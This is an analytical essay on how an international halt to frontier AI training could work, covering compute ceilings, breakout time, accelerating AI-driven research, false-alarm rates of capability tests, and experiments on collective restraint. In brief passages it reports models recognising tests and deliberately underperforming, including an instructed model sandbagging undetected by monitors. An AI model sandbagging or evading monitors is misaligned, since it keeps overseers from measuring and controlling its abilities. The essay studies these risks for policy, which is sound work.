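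The comparison with AI is weakest on whether progress speeds up further progress. Enriched uranium gives a violator a head start, as the fall from 5,000 kg to 1,750 kg shows, but it doesn't make centrifuges faster. An AI model can provide a head start and also speed up the remaining work, so an estimate of breakout time has to include a guess about how much the permitted models would help a violator.

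Uranium enrichment also has a known endpoint. A simple bomb needs about 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and analysts could calculate how long a given set of centrifuges would take to produce it. No one knows the equivalent for AI, so the breakout method has the same problem as MIRI's ceiling, because nobody can count back two years from an unknown point. The method does add an explicit allowance for error.

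AI may be easier to control in one respect. Several countries can make parts for centrifuges, but only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it produces about 60 a year. The breakout proposal relies on this to limit the supply of new chips. Controlling ASML's machines would not affect the large stock of chips already in use, so the proposal also includes monitoring those chips and capping how many one organisation may hold.

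### How the margin shrinks

As algorithms improve, a fixed compute ceiling allows more capable models. For its treaty, MIRI used the lowest of the rates given earlier, at which the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years, 10^24 FLOP would do what takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the start, which is about twice the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B. A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, chosen to be below the near-frontier models of 2025, would by then allow better models than those.

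MIRI expected this, since it imagined the treaty taking effect one or two years after publication, and set the ceiling so low partly for that reason. But a month after publishing the draft, it put out a much higher estimate of the rate of progress. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at models released from 2023 to 2025 and identified those that had reached each level of capability with the least compute so far. The best-fit lines through them implied that the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. After allowing for other evidence, the post's forecast for the following year was a factor of about 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

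Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion piece from a research group that tracks AI trends, gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The table shows how these rates would affect MIRI's ceiling and the thousandfold gap between it and the hypothetical dangerous model at 10^27.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | What 10^24 FLOP can do after two years, in today's FLOP | Time until 10^24 is enough for the dangerous model |
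|---|---|---|
| 3× | 9 × 10^24 | 6.3 years |
| 10× | 10^26 | 3 years |
| 20× | 4 × 10^26 | 2.3 years |
| 60× | 3.6 × 10^27 | 1.7 years |

The higher rates are probably too pessimistic for this purpose. They describe catching up with a capability that someone has already reached, which is easier than reaching it first, partly because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a better one. Under a halt, developers would have no legal model beyond the frontier to copy. Benchmarks may also exaggerate progress if developers tune their models to them. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one participant thought 16- to 26-fold falls in the cost of reaching a benchmark score were reasonable, or perhaps slightly high, but that they overstated catch-up progress.

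Still, a treaty that is safe only if the threefold figure is right would be hard to defend. More than a year has passed since MIRI chose its ceiling. If efficiency has improved 20-fold a year, 10^24 FLOP would now do what took 2 × 10^25 FLOP in November 2025. The latter figure is above 10^25 FLOP, a mark GPT-4 was the first model to pass.

A given model would also need fewer chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that, at the threefold rate, a model that needs 10,000 H100s today would need only about 1,000 in two years. The 100,000 seized chips described above would then produce a dangerous model in 13 days rather than 117. Inspectors would also have to find much smaller data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* warns that if the trend continued for long enough, ordinary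 consumer computers would become dangerous.

Progress can also come in jumps. The same draft cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. A treaty body that checked the trend once a year could miss a jump of that size until someone had used it.

### Whether a cap slows its own erosion

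These calculations assume that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate under a halt, but progress might slow if it depends on building ever larger models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to the move from an older design to the transformer and to a better balance between model size and the amount of data. The benefits of both changes grow with scale. In the experiments, the advantage of a modern transformer over the older design grew from 6.3 times at 10^15 FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If much of the apparent progress in algorithms comes from the growing benefits of scale, then a halt on scaling would also stop a good part of that progress.

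However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the conclusions about large models depend on extending the curves to 10^23. Epoch AI calls that extrapolation heroic. It also notes that capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute. It thinks this is better explained by improvements in data, which people can still make under a compute ceiling.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined how much compute researchers had needed to develop 36 innovations used in two leading models. Half of them would still have been possible with compute capped at the amount used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or with only eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. That half may not account for half the benefit, so this doesn't directly contradict the finding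 about scale. But it shows that a hidden team could do plenty of useful research with very little hardware.

That is why MIRI's treaty restricts research as well as training. Inspectors would check that monitored runs used only methods from before the agreement, and an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of a violation. If the restrictions worked, the rates in the table would apply mainly to the years before the treaty took effect. Otherwise, a secret project could use better methods while legal runs kept to the older ones.

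### A doubled pace

The 2025 calculations came before the best evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, examined research at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. It had access to internal data on model performance, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

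The published part of the case depends heavily on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress on that index since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, so a rival government looking only at public releases would have seen a smaller change.

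Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other companies lowers the figure to 1.4. Either Anthropic's older scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. METR very tentatively attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year.

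Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways. Inspectors enforcing a halt between states would face the same difficulty, since the data that best shows how close a country is to the threshold may also help a rival reach it.

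If the work between the permitted level and the forbidden one would have taken 12 months at the old pace, it takes a little over six months at 1.9 times that pace. At the two ends of METR's interval, it takes eight months and just over four months. These figures assume a constant pace. If the pace started at twice the old rate and doubled again over the following year, 12 months of work would take about five months, and three years of work would take about one year.

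The last figure is a problem for the breakout proposal, whose three-year target was meant to leave a year even if the estimate was wrong by a factor of three. Compounding acceleration could use up that whole margin by itself, although the proposal dates from September 2026 and may already allow for some acceleration. Negotiators would need to know which pace an estimate of breakout time was based on, because an estimate made at the 2024 pace could be off by half even without any other error.

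The effect on a compute ceiling is larger, and *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why. Capability grows through more training compute and better software. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year. To double the total from two units to four while compute still adds one, software has to add three, triple its earlier contribution. If software had contributed two units out of three, it would have to add five out of six, or 2.5 times as much. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, therefore estimates that when overall progress doubles, software is improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast.

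A compute ceiling limits only the first source. If the old rate of software progress was threefold a year, speeding it up by those factors gives between 16-fold and 27-fold a year. The thousandfold gap under MIRI's ceiling would then close in 2.1 to 2.5 years instead of 6.3. This worst case assumes that research continues at full speed during the halt. A hidden team would have fewer colleagues and fewer chips for experiments, but if it had kept a copy of a leading model, it would still have the AI help that produced the acceleration.

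### If the frontier is already inside the zone

An early halt was supposed to come before a point that the leading models may already have reached. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has since passed its threshold for dramatic acceleration too. Anthropic said on 10 November that it had met that threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

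This evidence makes it hard to believe that a threshold set at the present frontier would leave a two-year margin, though it doesn't prove that states would treat that frontier as decisive. To be meaningfully below the expected advantage, the threshold has to be below models that people are already using.

MIRI would apply the lower threshold only to new training. Every country would keep the models it has, which makes the treaty easier to sign because governments give up only future gains. This also avoids requiring developers to prove to rivals that they have deleted every copy of a model, which no developer can do.

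But this depends on the existing models being fairly harmless. MIRI itself says that controls on training are no longer enough once a model can do great damage in use or substantially automate AI research. If today's models double the speed of research, they have at least begun to automate it. The treaty body could respond by lowering the ceiling. Its director could make an emergency change for up to thirty days without the approval of the United States and China, and the body could test new models to decide whether a longer change was necessary. A lower ceiling would still leave the old models running. Governments could forbid their use in AI research, but inspectors would then have to monitor how people use models as well as what they train, and MIRI regards such controls as more invasive.

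In September, the breakout author estimated that AI was one to two years from fully improving itself. The author wanted a margin of two to three years, and so suggested deleting at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. The author would also allow the threshold to be lowered later. For example, if someone leaked a method that made training 20% more efficient, the authorities might order the strongest permitted model destroyed and fall back to the one before it.

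The Iran deal is a precedent for a state giving up something it already has. Iran eliminated 98% of its enriched uranium and removed more than 13,000 centrifuges, two-thirds of its total, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Inspectors could weigh the uranium and watch the stored centrifuges, but a copy of a model fits on a few disks. Iran was also under pressure from much stronger countries, and no one can put similar pressure on the United States or China. A leader asked to delete its best model would be giving up something valuable it already had, which is the situation an early threshold was meant to avoid. And if the threshold can be lowered at any time, companies and governments will have less reason to invest in whatever is just below it.

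Deletion would also gain less time than it seems. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and the essay puts the best of these six to eight months behind the leading closed ones. Deleting every closed model would therefore set a violator back by at most about eight months. Added to the essay's estimate of one to two years, that gives a breakout time of 18 to 32 months, which reaches the minimum target only if the more relaxed estimates are right. If AI that can replace the best researchers would otherwise arrive by the end of 2027, the total is at most about 21 months. Limits on chips would have to provide the remaining time, and open models improve while governments negotiate.

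## Weaker evidence and false alarms

If a halt threshold is below the level of models already in use, governments would have to halt because of harm that those models might lead to but that nobody has yet suffered. Testers can measure only the skills that would have to come before that harm, and someone must then judge how likely those skills are to lead to it. The lower the threshold, the more the case for halting depends on that judgment.

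OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report on a programming model, shows how indirect the tests are. To judge whether the model could help run large cyberattacks, OpenAI studied past incidents that did severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding serious security flaws, automating an attack from beginning to end, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid detection. It then chose a benchmark for each skill. One is a set of hacking puzzles with scripted solutions, another has the model attack flawed web applications, and the third has it break into an imitation network. No defenders watch that network, and the puzzles leave out the planning and adaptation that a real campaign needs. OpenAI therefore treats reaching the pass marks on all three, which it calls canary thresholds, as necessary for the dangerous ability but not sufficient.

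Older fields have much firmer evidence than AI does for linking a measurement to harm. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), from the language model developer Cohere, gives the examples of low birth weight in infants and the risk of aircraft hitting obstacles near airports. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, notes that aviation regulators can set an acceptable chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have data on past failures and understand how they happen. AI has no such history, so most companies' safety frameworks use capability thresholds, which the Forum considers a proxy for risk that is easier to measure than the risk itself.

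A compute threshold is even more indirect. Cohere notes that Falcon, a model with 180 billion parameters (its adjustable internal numbers), did worse than a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion. A compute threshold between the two would have flagged the weaker model but not the stronger one.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, calls the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, and evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Governments that act early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed. The first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), went a little further, warning that a sudden leap in capabilities could make it impossible to reduce the danger. A United Nations scientific panel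 reached much the same view in July, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

Waiting is becoming a less certain way to get better evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and that in experiments some have deliberately done worse when tested, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of its GPT-6 Astra model describes tests in which the company pushed the model to evade its monitors, and Astra could sandbag without the monitors detecting it. It had been instructed to do so, and in other tests it was less likely than its predecessor to break security rules. Still, with a high halt threshold, the decision to stop would depend on testing the models best able to defeat the tests.

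### What an alarm means

Even a fairly good test produces mostly false alarms if real danger is rare. As an invented example, suppose a test catches 80% of dangerous models, meaning those that would lead to the feared harm if development continued, and wrongly flags 20% of safe ones. If 5% of the models that reach an early threshold are dangerous, about 83% of the alarms at that threshold would be false. If 40% of the models that reach a late threshold are dangerous, about 27% of the alarms would be false.

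| Out of 1,000 models tested | Early threshold | Late threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 50 | 400 |
| Dangerous models that the test flags | 40 | 320 |
| Safe models that the test flags | 190 | 120 |
| Chance of danger after an alarm | 17% | 73% |
| Chance of danger after a clean result | 1.3% | 14% |

The test is equally accurate in both columns. An early alarm is weaker evidence because there are 19 safe models for every dangerous one, so even a modest error rate produces 190 false alarms, compared with 40 true ones.

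A better test would help, but for an early alarm to mean a 73% chance of danger, the test would have to wrongly flag fewer than 1.6% of safe models instead of 20%. Running a second test of the same quality, and flagging only models that fail both, would raise the chance of danger to 46% if the two tests make their mistakes independently. They might well share a weakness, such as relying on questions that the model had seen in training.

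The last row of the table is more favourable to an early threshold, because the early test is quite good at ruling out danger even though it is poor at proving it. A model with a clean result at the early threshold is very unlikely to be dangerous, whereas one with a clean result at the late threshold still has a one in seven chance of being dangerous. If sandbagging cut the share of dangerous models that the late test catches from 80% to 50%, that chance would rise to 29%.

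### How sure a government has to be

A low chance of danger can still justify a halt if the harm is bad enough. Let C be the cost of a needless halt, L the loss from a missed danger, and p the chance that continuing would cause the harm. If a government halts, its expected cost from acting needlessly is (1 − p)C. If it continues, its expected loss is pL. Halting is better when

p > C/(C + L)

If missing a danger is 20 times as bad as halting needlessly, halting is justified when the chance of danger is above 1/21, or about 5%. An early alarm means a 17% chance of danger, so halting is right even though about five in six of these alarms are false.

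On these figures, the late threshold also has the weakness that a clean test result leaves a 14% chance of danger. That is nearly three times the bar, so a government following the rule would halt whatever the test found. If it followed the test result instead, its mistakes over 1,000 models would do as much harm as 1,720 needless halts, compared with 600 if it halted every time. At the early threshold, following the test result would do as much harm as 390 needless halts, compared with 950 for always halting and 1,000 for never halting. So the test is worth running at the early threshold, where its result can change the decision.

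The rule overstates the case for halting because it treats the choice as halt now or never. A government could also continue and test again at a higher threshold. If a later halt had better than about a 76% chance of coming in time, the loss at stake now would be less than a quarter of L, and an early alarm would no longer justify stopping. The argument therefore depends on doubt that states would still agree to stop later.

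The rule also assumes that halting prevents the loss. If halts worked only a quarter of the time because of cheating, the bar would rise to about 17%, roughly level with the early alarm.

There is no agreement on L. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the international safety report, puts it very high. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (September 2026), he called uncontrolled AI an unprecedented threat and argued that the companies building it have no convincing technical solution. The legal blog Inside Privacy notes, however, that experts differ widely on how likely people are to lose control of AI. If L were 1,000 times C, the bar would be 0.1%, and the rule would call for a halt even after a clean result at the early threshold. It would then no longer guide the use of tests, because it would call for stopping whatever they showed.

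Cohere argues that models above a compute threshold may be no riskier than those below it, and that scrutinising them could draw safety researchers away from harms that are already happening. Cohere sells AI models and so has an interest in light regulation, but its evidence that small models can outperform large ones doesn't depend on that interest. Its argument was about reporting and scrutiny, which are far less disruptive than a halt.

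C may be smaller than it looks, because a halt sacrifices less if unrestrained development would waste much of AI's benefit anyway. Maria Ressa, who chairs the UN panel with Bengio, thinks humanity will miss the gains AI promises if the world stays on its present course. Bengio and colleagues suggest that misuse and malfunctions can put people off using AI.

Better science could narrow these disagreements without settling them. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) argues that each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept, and that the same kind of dispute will arise over AI. An opponent of a halt could cite every uncertainty in a test as a reason to discard the result, while a supporter with a high enough estimate of L could cite the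 same uncertainty as a reason to stop.

### Acting on a danger nobody could rule out

Developers have already acted on weak evidence several times. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a set of stronger protections against theft and against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined that the model needed these protections, but its policy required them unless the company had shown that a model was far enough below a capability threshold. It had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them. Opus 4 did clearly better on the main tests, and Anthropic could not rule out that it needed the stronger protections.

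The measures included software that blocks weapons-related answers and more than 100 security controls, such as a limit on how fast data can leave the company's systems. Anthropic wanted to practise using them before they were essential, and it reserved the right to remove them if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

Two months later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) similarly classed a model that could browse the web and carry out tasks as "High" for biological and chemical risk, a rating for models that might meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. The company had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, and the test results were mixed. The model did no better than earlier ones on one set of virology questions, and it remained below the typical expert on questions about faulty laboratory procedures. But it correctly answered four of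 ten very hard biology questions chosen by outside testers, while o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had averaged 1.5.

Seven biosecurity experts who each spent several hours with the model thought it could greatly help people who already had laboratory experience, but found that it gave wrong details that could set even semi-experienced users back by months. OpenAI decided to act partly because its earlier models had been close to the threshold. Each improvement looked minor by itself, but several together could move a model past the threshold without any single test showing when this happened. One OpenAI employee, quoted by Fortune (2025), thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without the added safeguards.

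OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same precautionary classification, and Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out biological danger. OpenAI then extended the approach to cyberattacks, predicting in November 2025 that its models would soon cross its High threshold for hacking. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three canary thresholds in February 2026, and OpenAI treated it as High without being certain that it had the dangerous ability. On two of the three benchmarks, it scored about the same as its predecessor, matching it on the hacking puzzles and scoring 90% against 87% on the web applications. If a halt depended on scores like these, a few percentage points could determine whether it was triggered.

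The most serious case so far came in August, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached "Critical", the highest level in its policy on dangerous capabilities. The previous models, the GPT-5.6 series, were more capable at hacking than any earlier OpenAI model but had fallen short of that level. This time the alarm affected development as well as release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards.

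Twenty-five days later, the company had gathered more evidence and now believed that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the model could, with the right tools, find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra two days later, on 3 September, with stricter isolation inside the company and monitoring of the model's actions.

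Astra shows that "cannot rule out" can be a good early warning. It is much weaker evidence about harm, because OpenAI verified an ability, and nobody will learn what the model would have done without the safeguards. A record of halts would have the same problem, because a halt that prevents harm looks just like a false alarm. Governments therefore could not estimate error rates such as the 80% and 20% in the example simply by counting the halts that turned out to be necessary.

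These cases also involved much less disruptive measures than a halt. The added safeguards didn't stop any class of training, and even the slowdown on Astra ended within four weeks, when Astra was released. If safeguards did a hundredth of the harm of a needless halt and were equally effective, the probability of danger needed to justify them would fall from about 5% to 0.05%. It was therefore reasonable for companies to adopt them on a weak suspicion, but this is very weak evidence of whether governments would stop training their best models on the same grounds.

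A halt agreement would still have to specify who bears the burden of proof. The 2025 edition of the safety report describes some schemes in which new evidence of danger triggers precautions, and others in which developers must provide evidence of safety before release. A "cannot rule out" standard is closer to the second kind. Suppose that, among 1,000 models of which 50 are dangerous, adopting this standard raised the share of dangerous models caught at the early threshold from 80% to 95%, but also raised the share of safe models flagged from 20% to 50%. Missed dangers would fall from 10 to between two and three, but false alarms would rise from 190 to 475, and only 9% of flagged models would be dangerous. The stricter standard would be worthwhile only if a missed danger were more than 38 times as bad as a needless halt.

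### What a needless halt costs

The most obvious harm of a false alarm is losing the benefits the blocked models would have brought. Bengio and colleagues point to existing uses in healthcare, scientific research and education. Most of those uses could continue under a treaty that let people keep today's models, so the loss would be missed improvements, and it would grow with each month of the halt.

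Astra's safeguards give some idea, on a much smaller scale, of the harm a false alarm can do. OpenAI warned that they might flag legitimate activity as misuse and interrupt tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). ChatGPT users may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but a task that another company's software runs on the model stops. A developer can correct such a mistake for one user, but a mistaken halt would end only if rival governments agreed that it was a mistake.

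A false alarm also makes the next alarm less credible. At the early threshold, there is a 56% chance that the first three alarms would all be false, if they were independent. The test would be working as designed, but a government that had halted three times and seen no catastrophe would probably find it hard to justify a fourth halt. Publishing the expected rate of false alarms in advance might help a little, but opponents could quote it, and five in six sounds terrible to anyone who hasn't weighed the harm of false alarms against the harm of missed ones.

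Ending a halt also carries a danger, because chips and better methods may accumulate while training is on hold, and the first large run afterwards could then be a much bigger jump than any before it. Suppose that each year the stock of chips doubled and the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold. After a two-year halt, developers could train a model with four times the chips and methods nine times as efficient, the equivalent of 36 times the computation used for the last model before the halt.

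Without a halt, developers might have covered the same distance over a little more than three generations of models, in steps of about threefold. Testers could have examined each generation, and rivals would have had time to respond. A single jump removes those opportunities. It is also the sort of sudden shift in power that makes bargaining break down in Powell's model of war.

The decision rule can include this risk. If the jump on resuming had a chance r of causing the loss, the bar for halting would rise from C/(C + L) to (C + rL)/(C + L). With L still at 20 times C, a 5% chance would raise the bar to about 10%. A chance of roughly 13% would raise it to the level of danger implied by an early alarm, and halting on that alarm would no longer be worthwhile.

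How much accumulates depends on the treaty. If companies cannot train larger models, they have less reason to buy chips, although they would still want chips to run existing models. Limits on chips and research would reduce the jump further. The parties could also lift the halt in stages, tripling the permitted level and testing each time. This seems the most practical protection if the halt ends by agreement. It would help little if the agreement collapsed, because each government would rush to train before its rivals and nobody would enforce the stages.

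An early halt is more exposed to this problem than a late one, because it is more likely to be a false alarm and may have to last longer before anyone can show that it is safe to continue. But it also starts with less dangerous models, so a jump would have to be larger to be disastrous. Which effect matters more depends on how long the halt lasts and how fast hidden progress continues, and nobody has a reliable estimate of either.

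### Monitoring first and halting later

False alarms are less disruptive if a low threshold triggers a limited response and only a higher one triggers a halt. Companies already use tiered responses. Under OpenAI's policy, a High model needs safeguards before release, while a Critical one also needs them during development. MIRI's treaty allows training in a band below its ceiling, provided it is monitored. The Frontier Model Forum likewise recommends using compute only as a first filter, to pick out models for closer examination.

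Monitoring can also improve the evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) addresses the evidence dilemma by recommending mechanisms that regularly generate evidence about AI's risks and benefits, so that policymakers learn more while they wait. If the early threshold followed this approach, a first alarm would trigger inspections and further tests, and only a second alarm would trigger a halt.

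Whether this helps depends on how much the second test adds. In the table, the better test catches 95% of the dangerous models that reach it and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. The costs do not include monitoring.

| Response to an early alarm | Needless halts per 1,000 models | Missed dangers | Total cost if L = 20C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt at once | 190 | 10 | 390C |
| Monitor, then run a test of the same quality | 38 | 18 | 398C |
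| Monitor, then run a better test | 19 | 12 | 259C |

A second test of the same quality removes four-fifths of the needless halts but misses eight more dangerous models. If a missed danger is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, these two effects almost cancel out. The graded response is better than halting at once only if that ratio is below 19. A better second test raises the break-even ratio to about 85, so most of the graded response's value comes from what inspectors learn during the monitoring.

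The calculation assumes that no harm happens while they are learning, and that a halt is still possible afterwards. Daley stresses timing, because if inspectors detect a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning. Daley therefore wants checks during training, a quick way to challenge suspicious activity, and penalties that rise in steps, such as tighter inspections and then the loss of access to the other side's markets.

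Daley also considers an agreement that would provide only warning. The United States and China would each declare any training run above a set amount of compute and let the other monitor it, but development would continue. This is weaker than a cap and therefore easier to accept. Each side would be less likely to be surprised, and neither would have to give up a model because of an uncertain test. A false alarm would take up some of the inspectors' time and perhaps reveal a few secrets.

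Exposing secrets may be the larger drawback. Monitors who see enough to confirm that a run complies might also learn how quickly a country can gather chips and how its best laboratory works. Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment were a mild version of the same problem. If a government restricts what inspectors see, more doubt remains, and domestic opponents can demand more intrusive checks. Daley suggests designing the monitoring to reveal only whether a run complies, but considers this unproven against a determined state.

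Warning also has the strategic problem that an early halt was meant to avoid. Daley expects reciprocal warning to appeal to both sides when neither thinks a small lead will last. If a large lead could bring a lasting advantage, the leading state would gain by hiding its progress and would have little reason to take part in reciprocal warning. A graded agreement has the same problem if it reduces false alarms by moving the halt itself up to the level of expected strategic advantage.

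The graded approach therefore works best with both thresholds below the zone, so that monitoring begins very early and the halt still comes before the advantage looks decisive. Early monitoring would put inspectors and procedures in place before they were needed, much as Anthropic practised with its safeguards. But the thresholds must be far enough apart for monitoring to produce useful evidence, and better algorithms reduce that gap. If monitoring began at a tenth of the compute that triggered a halt, one year of progress at Epoch AI's tenfold yearly rate would close the gap. A new model trained with just enough compute to require monitoring would then be as capable as one that would originally have triggered the halt. The leading models may already be inside the zone, so there may be room for two thresholds only if governments begin monitoring models well behind the present frontier.

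## Experiments on stopping before an unknown danger point

A single government can use a rule to weigh a missed danger against a needless halt, but several governments would have to act on it together. Economists have studied joint restraint in laboratory games, drawn from climate change research, in which a group must make a sacrifice to avoid a disaster. The games resemble an AI halt because restraint is a burden, everyone gains if the others hold back, and the participants may not know exactly where the danger begins.

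### Known and uncertain danger points

The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg designed a game for groups of ten. Each player starts with €11 and can buy up to 20 poker chips for a joint project, ten at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Every chip anyone buys pays each player €0.05. If the group's total falls short of the danger point, every player loses €15, which comes out of a separate €20 if necessary. Before buying, each player proposes a total for the group and pledges a personal contribution, but neither is binding.

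Suppose everyone knows that the danger point is 150 chips. Leaving aside the €20, each player ends with €12.50 if everyone buys 15 chips and loses €4 if nobody buys any. A player who sees the others buying 15 has no reason to buy fewer, because skipping one chip saves €1 and costs €15. The group therefore has a coordination problem, in which each player will buy 15 chips if confident that the others will.

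If the danger point is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, the group still does best by buying all 200 chips, which leaves each player with €10. But skipping one expensive chip now raises the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, so the player loses 15 cents on average from the added risk, plus the 5 cents the chip would have paid. A player who skips all ten expensive chips comes out €8 ahead on average, while the other nine bear most of the added risk. Since every player has the same incentive, the game is now a prisoner's dilemma.

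Uncertainty about the size of the loss doesn't have this effect. If the loss were equally likely to be €10 or €20, skipping the crucial chip would still cost €15 on average. Barrett and Dannenberg's first study, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), confirmed both predictions. Fear of a known danger point made cooperation very likely even when players didn't know how bad the loss would be, but cooperation collapsed when they didn't know where the danger point was. So governments could perhaps agree to a halt without settling how bad an AI catastrophe would be. But the players all faced the same odds, whereas governments may disagree about whether there is a serious danger.

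### How narrow the uncertainty had to be

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) varied the width of the range while keeping its centre at 150. They compared five versions of the game, each played by 100 students in ten groups. The 150 and 100–200 versions came from the first study.

| Danger point (chips) | Average group total | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
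|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 153.5 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 117.4 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 112.9 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the 145–155 version, the other six groups had at least a 30% chance of escaping. With a range of 140–160, no group bought the 140 chips needed for any chance of escaping. In the widest version, one group had a 7% chance. Cooperation therefore held when players knew the danger point to within about 3% either way, but failed at 7%.

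The theory predicts a sharp break of this kind. If the loss is X, a chip costs c and the buyer gets b back from it, then buying the last chips is in each player's own interest only if

width of the range ≤ X/(c − b)

With a loss of €15, a cost of €1 and a return of €0.05, the limit is 15.8 chips, which is between the second version's range of 10 and the third's range of 20.

The 3% figure doesn't carry over to AI, because the limit depends on the stakes. If the loss were €150, the limit would be 158 chips, and even the widest range in the experiment would be narrow enough. Governments that feared extinction might hold back despite enormous uncertainty. But c is what a player gives up by holding back a little more, and that is greatest inside the zone of strategic advantage, where one more step in capability could decide the contest. Fear of an uncertain danger is therefore least reliable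 as a restraint in that zone, which is where a late halt would depend on it.

The players' pledges were a poor guide to their contributions. Average pledges stayed at around 15 chips in all five versions, while average contributions fell by half. Players facing wide ranges told the experimenters that they had made their proposals and pledges mainly to get others to contribute. Barrett and Dannenberg also review earlier experiments with shared resources, which found that people who don't know the size of a stock tend to overestimate it, take more, and expect others to take more too. A government unsure where dangerous AI begins might similarly overestimate how far it can safely go.

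### A certain line before an uncertain danger

An early halt threshold gives the parties a number they can all know, even if nobody knows where the danger is. In the 100–200 game, the equivalent would be an agreement to buy 200 chips, the only total that is safe wherever the danger point lies. Players proposed this total more often than any other. The most common pledge was the full 20 chips, which 32 of the 100 players made, but only two players bought that many.

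So a safe number that everyone can see isn't enough. Groups in the 150 game cooperated because falling one chip short would cost everyone €15. In the theory behind the experiments, Barrett describes an agreement of this kind as one that "nature herself enforces". A halt threshold set well below the danger lacks this natural enforcement, because a state that trains a model slightly above it will probably find that nothing bad happens. Its rivals will probably see this too, and may then wonder why they are still complying.

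The parties would have to supply the penalty themselves. In the 100–200 game, someone who breaks an agreement to buy 200 chips gains €8, so a fine of more than €8 would remove the temptation if the others always caught the cheat. If they caught only half of all cheats, the fine would have to exceed €16, which is more than the disaster costs a player. Barrett and Dannenberg draw a similar lesson for climate policy, pointing to the trade restrictions that back the treaty protecting the ozone layer. An early threshold does make penalties easier to design, because the parties can say exactly what counts as a violation.

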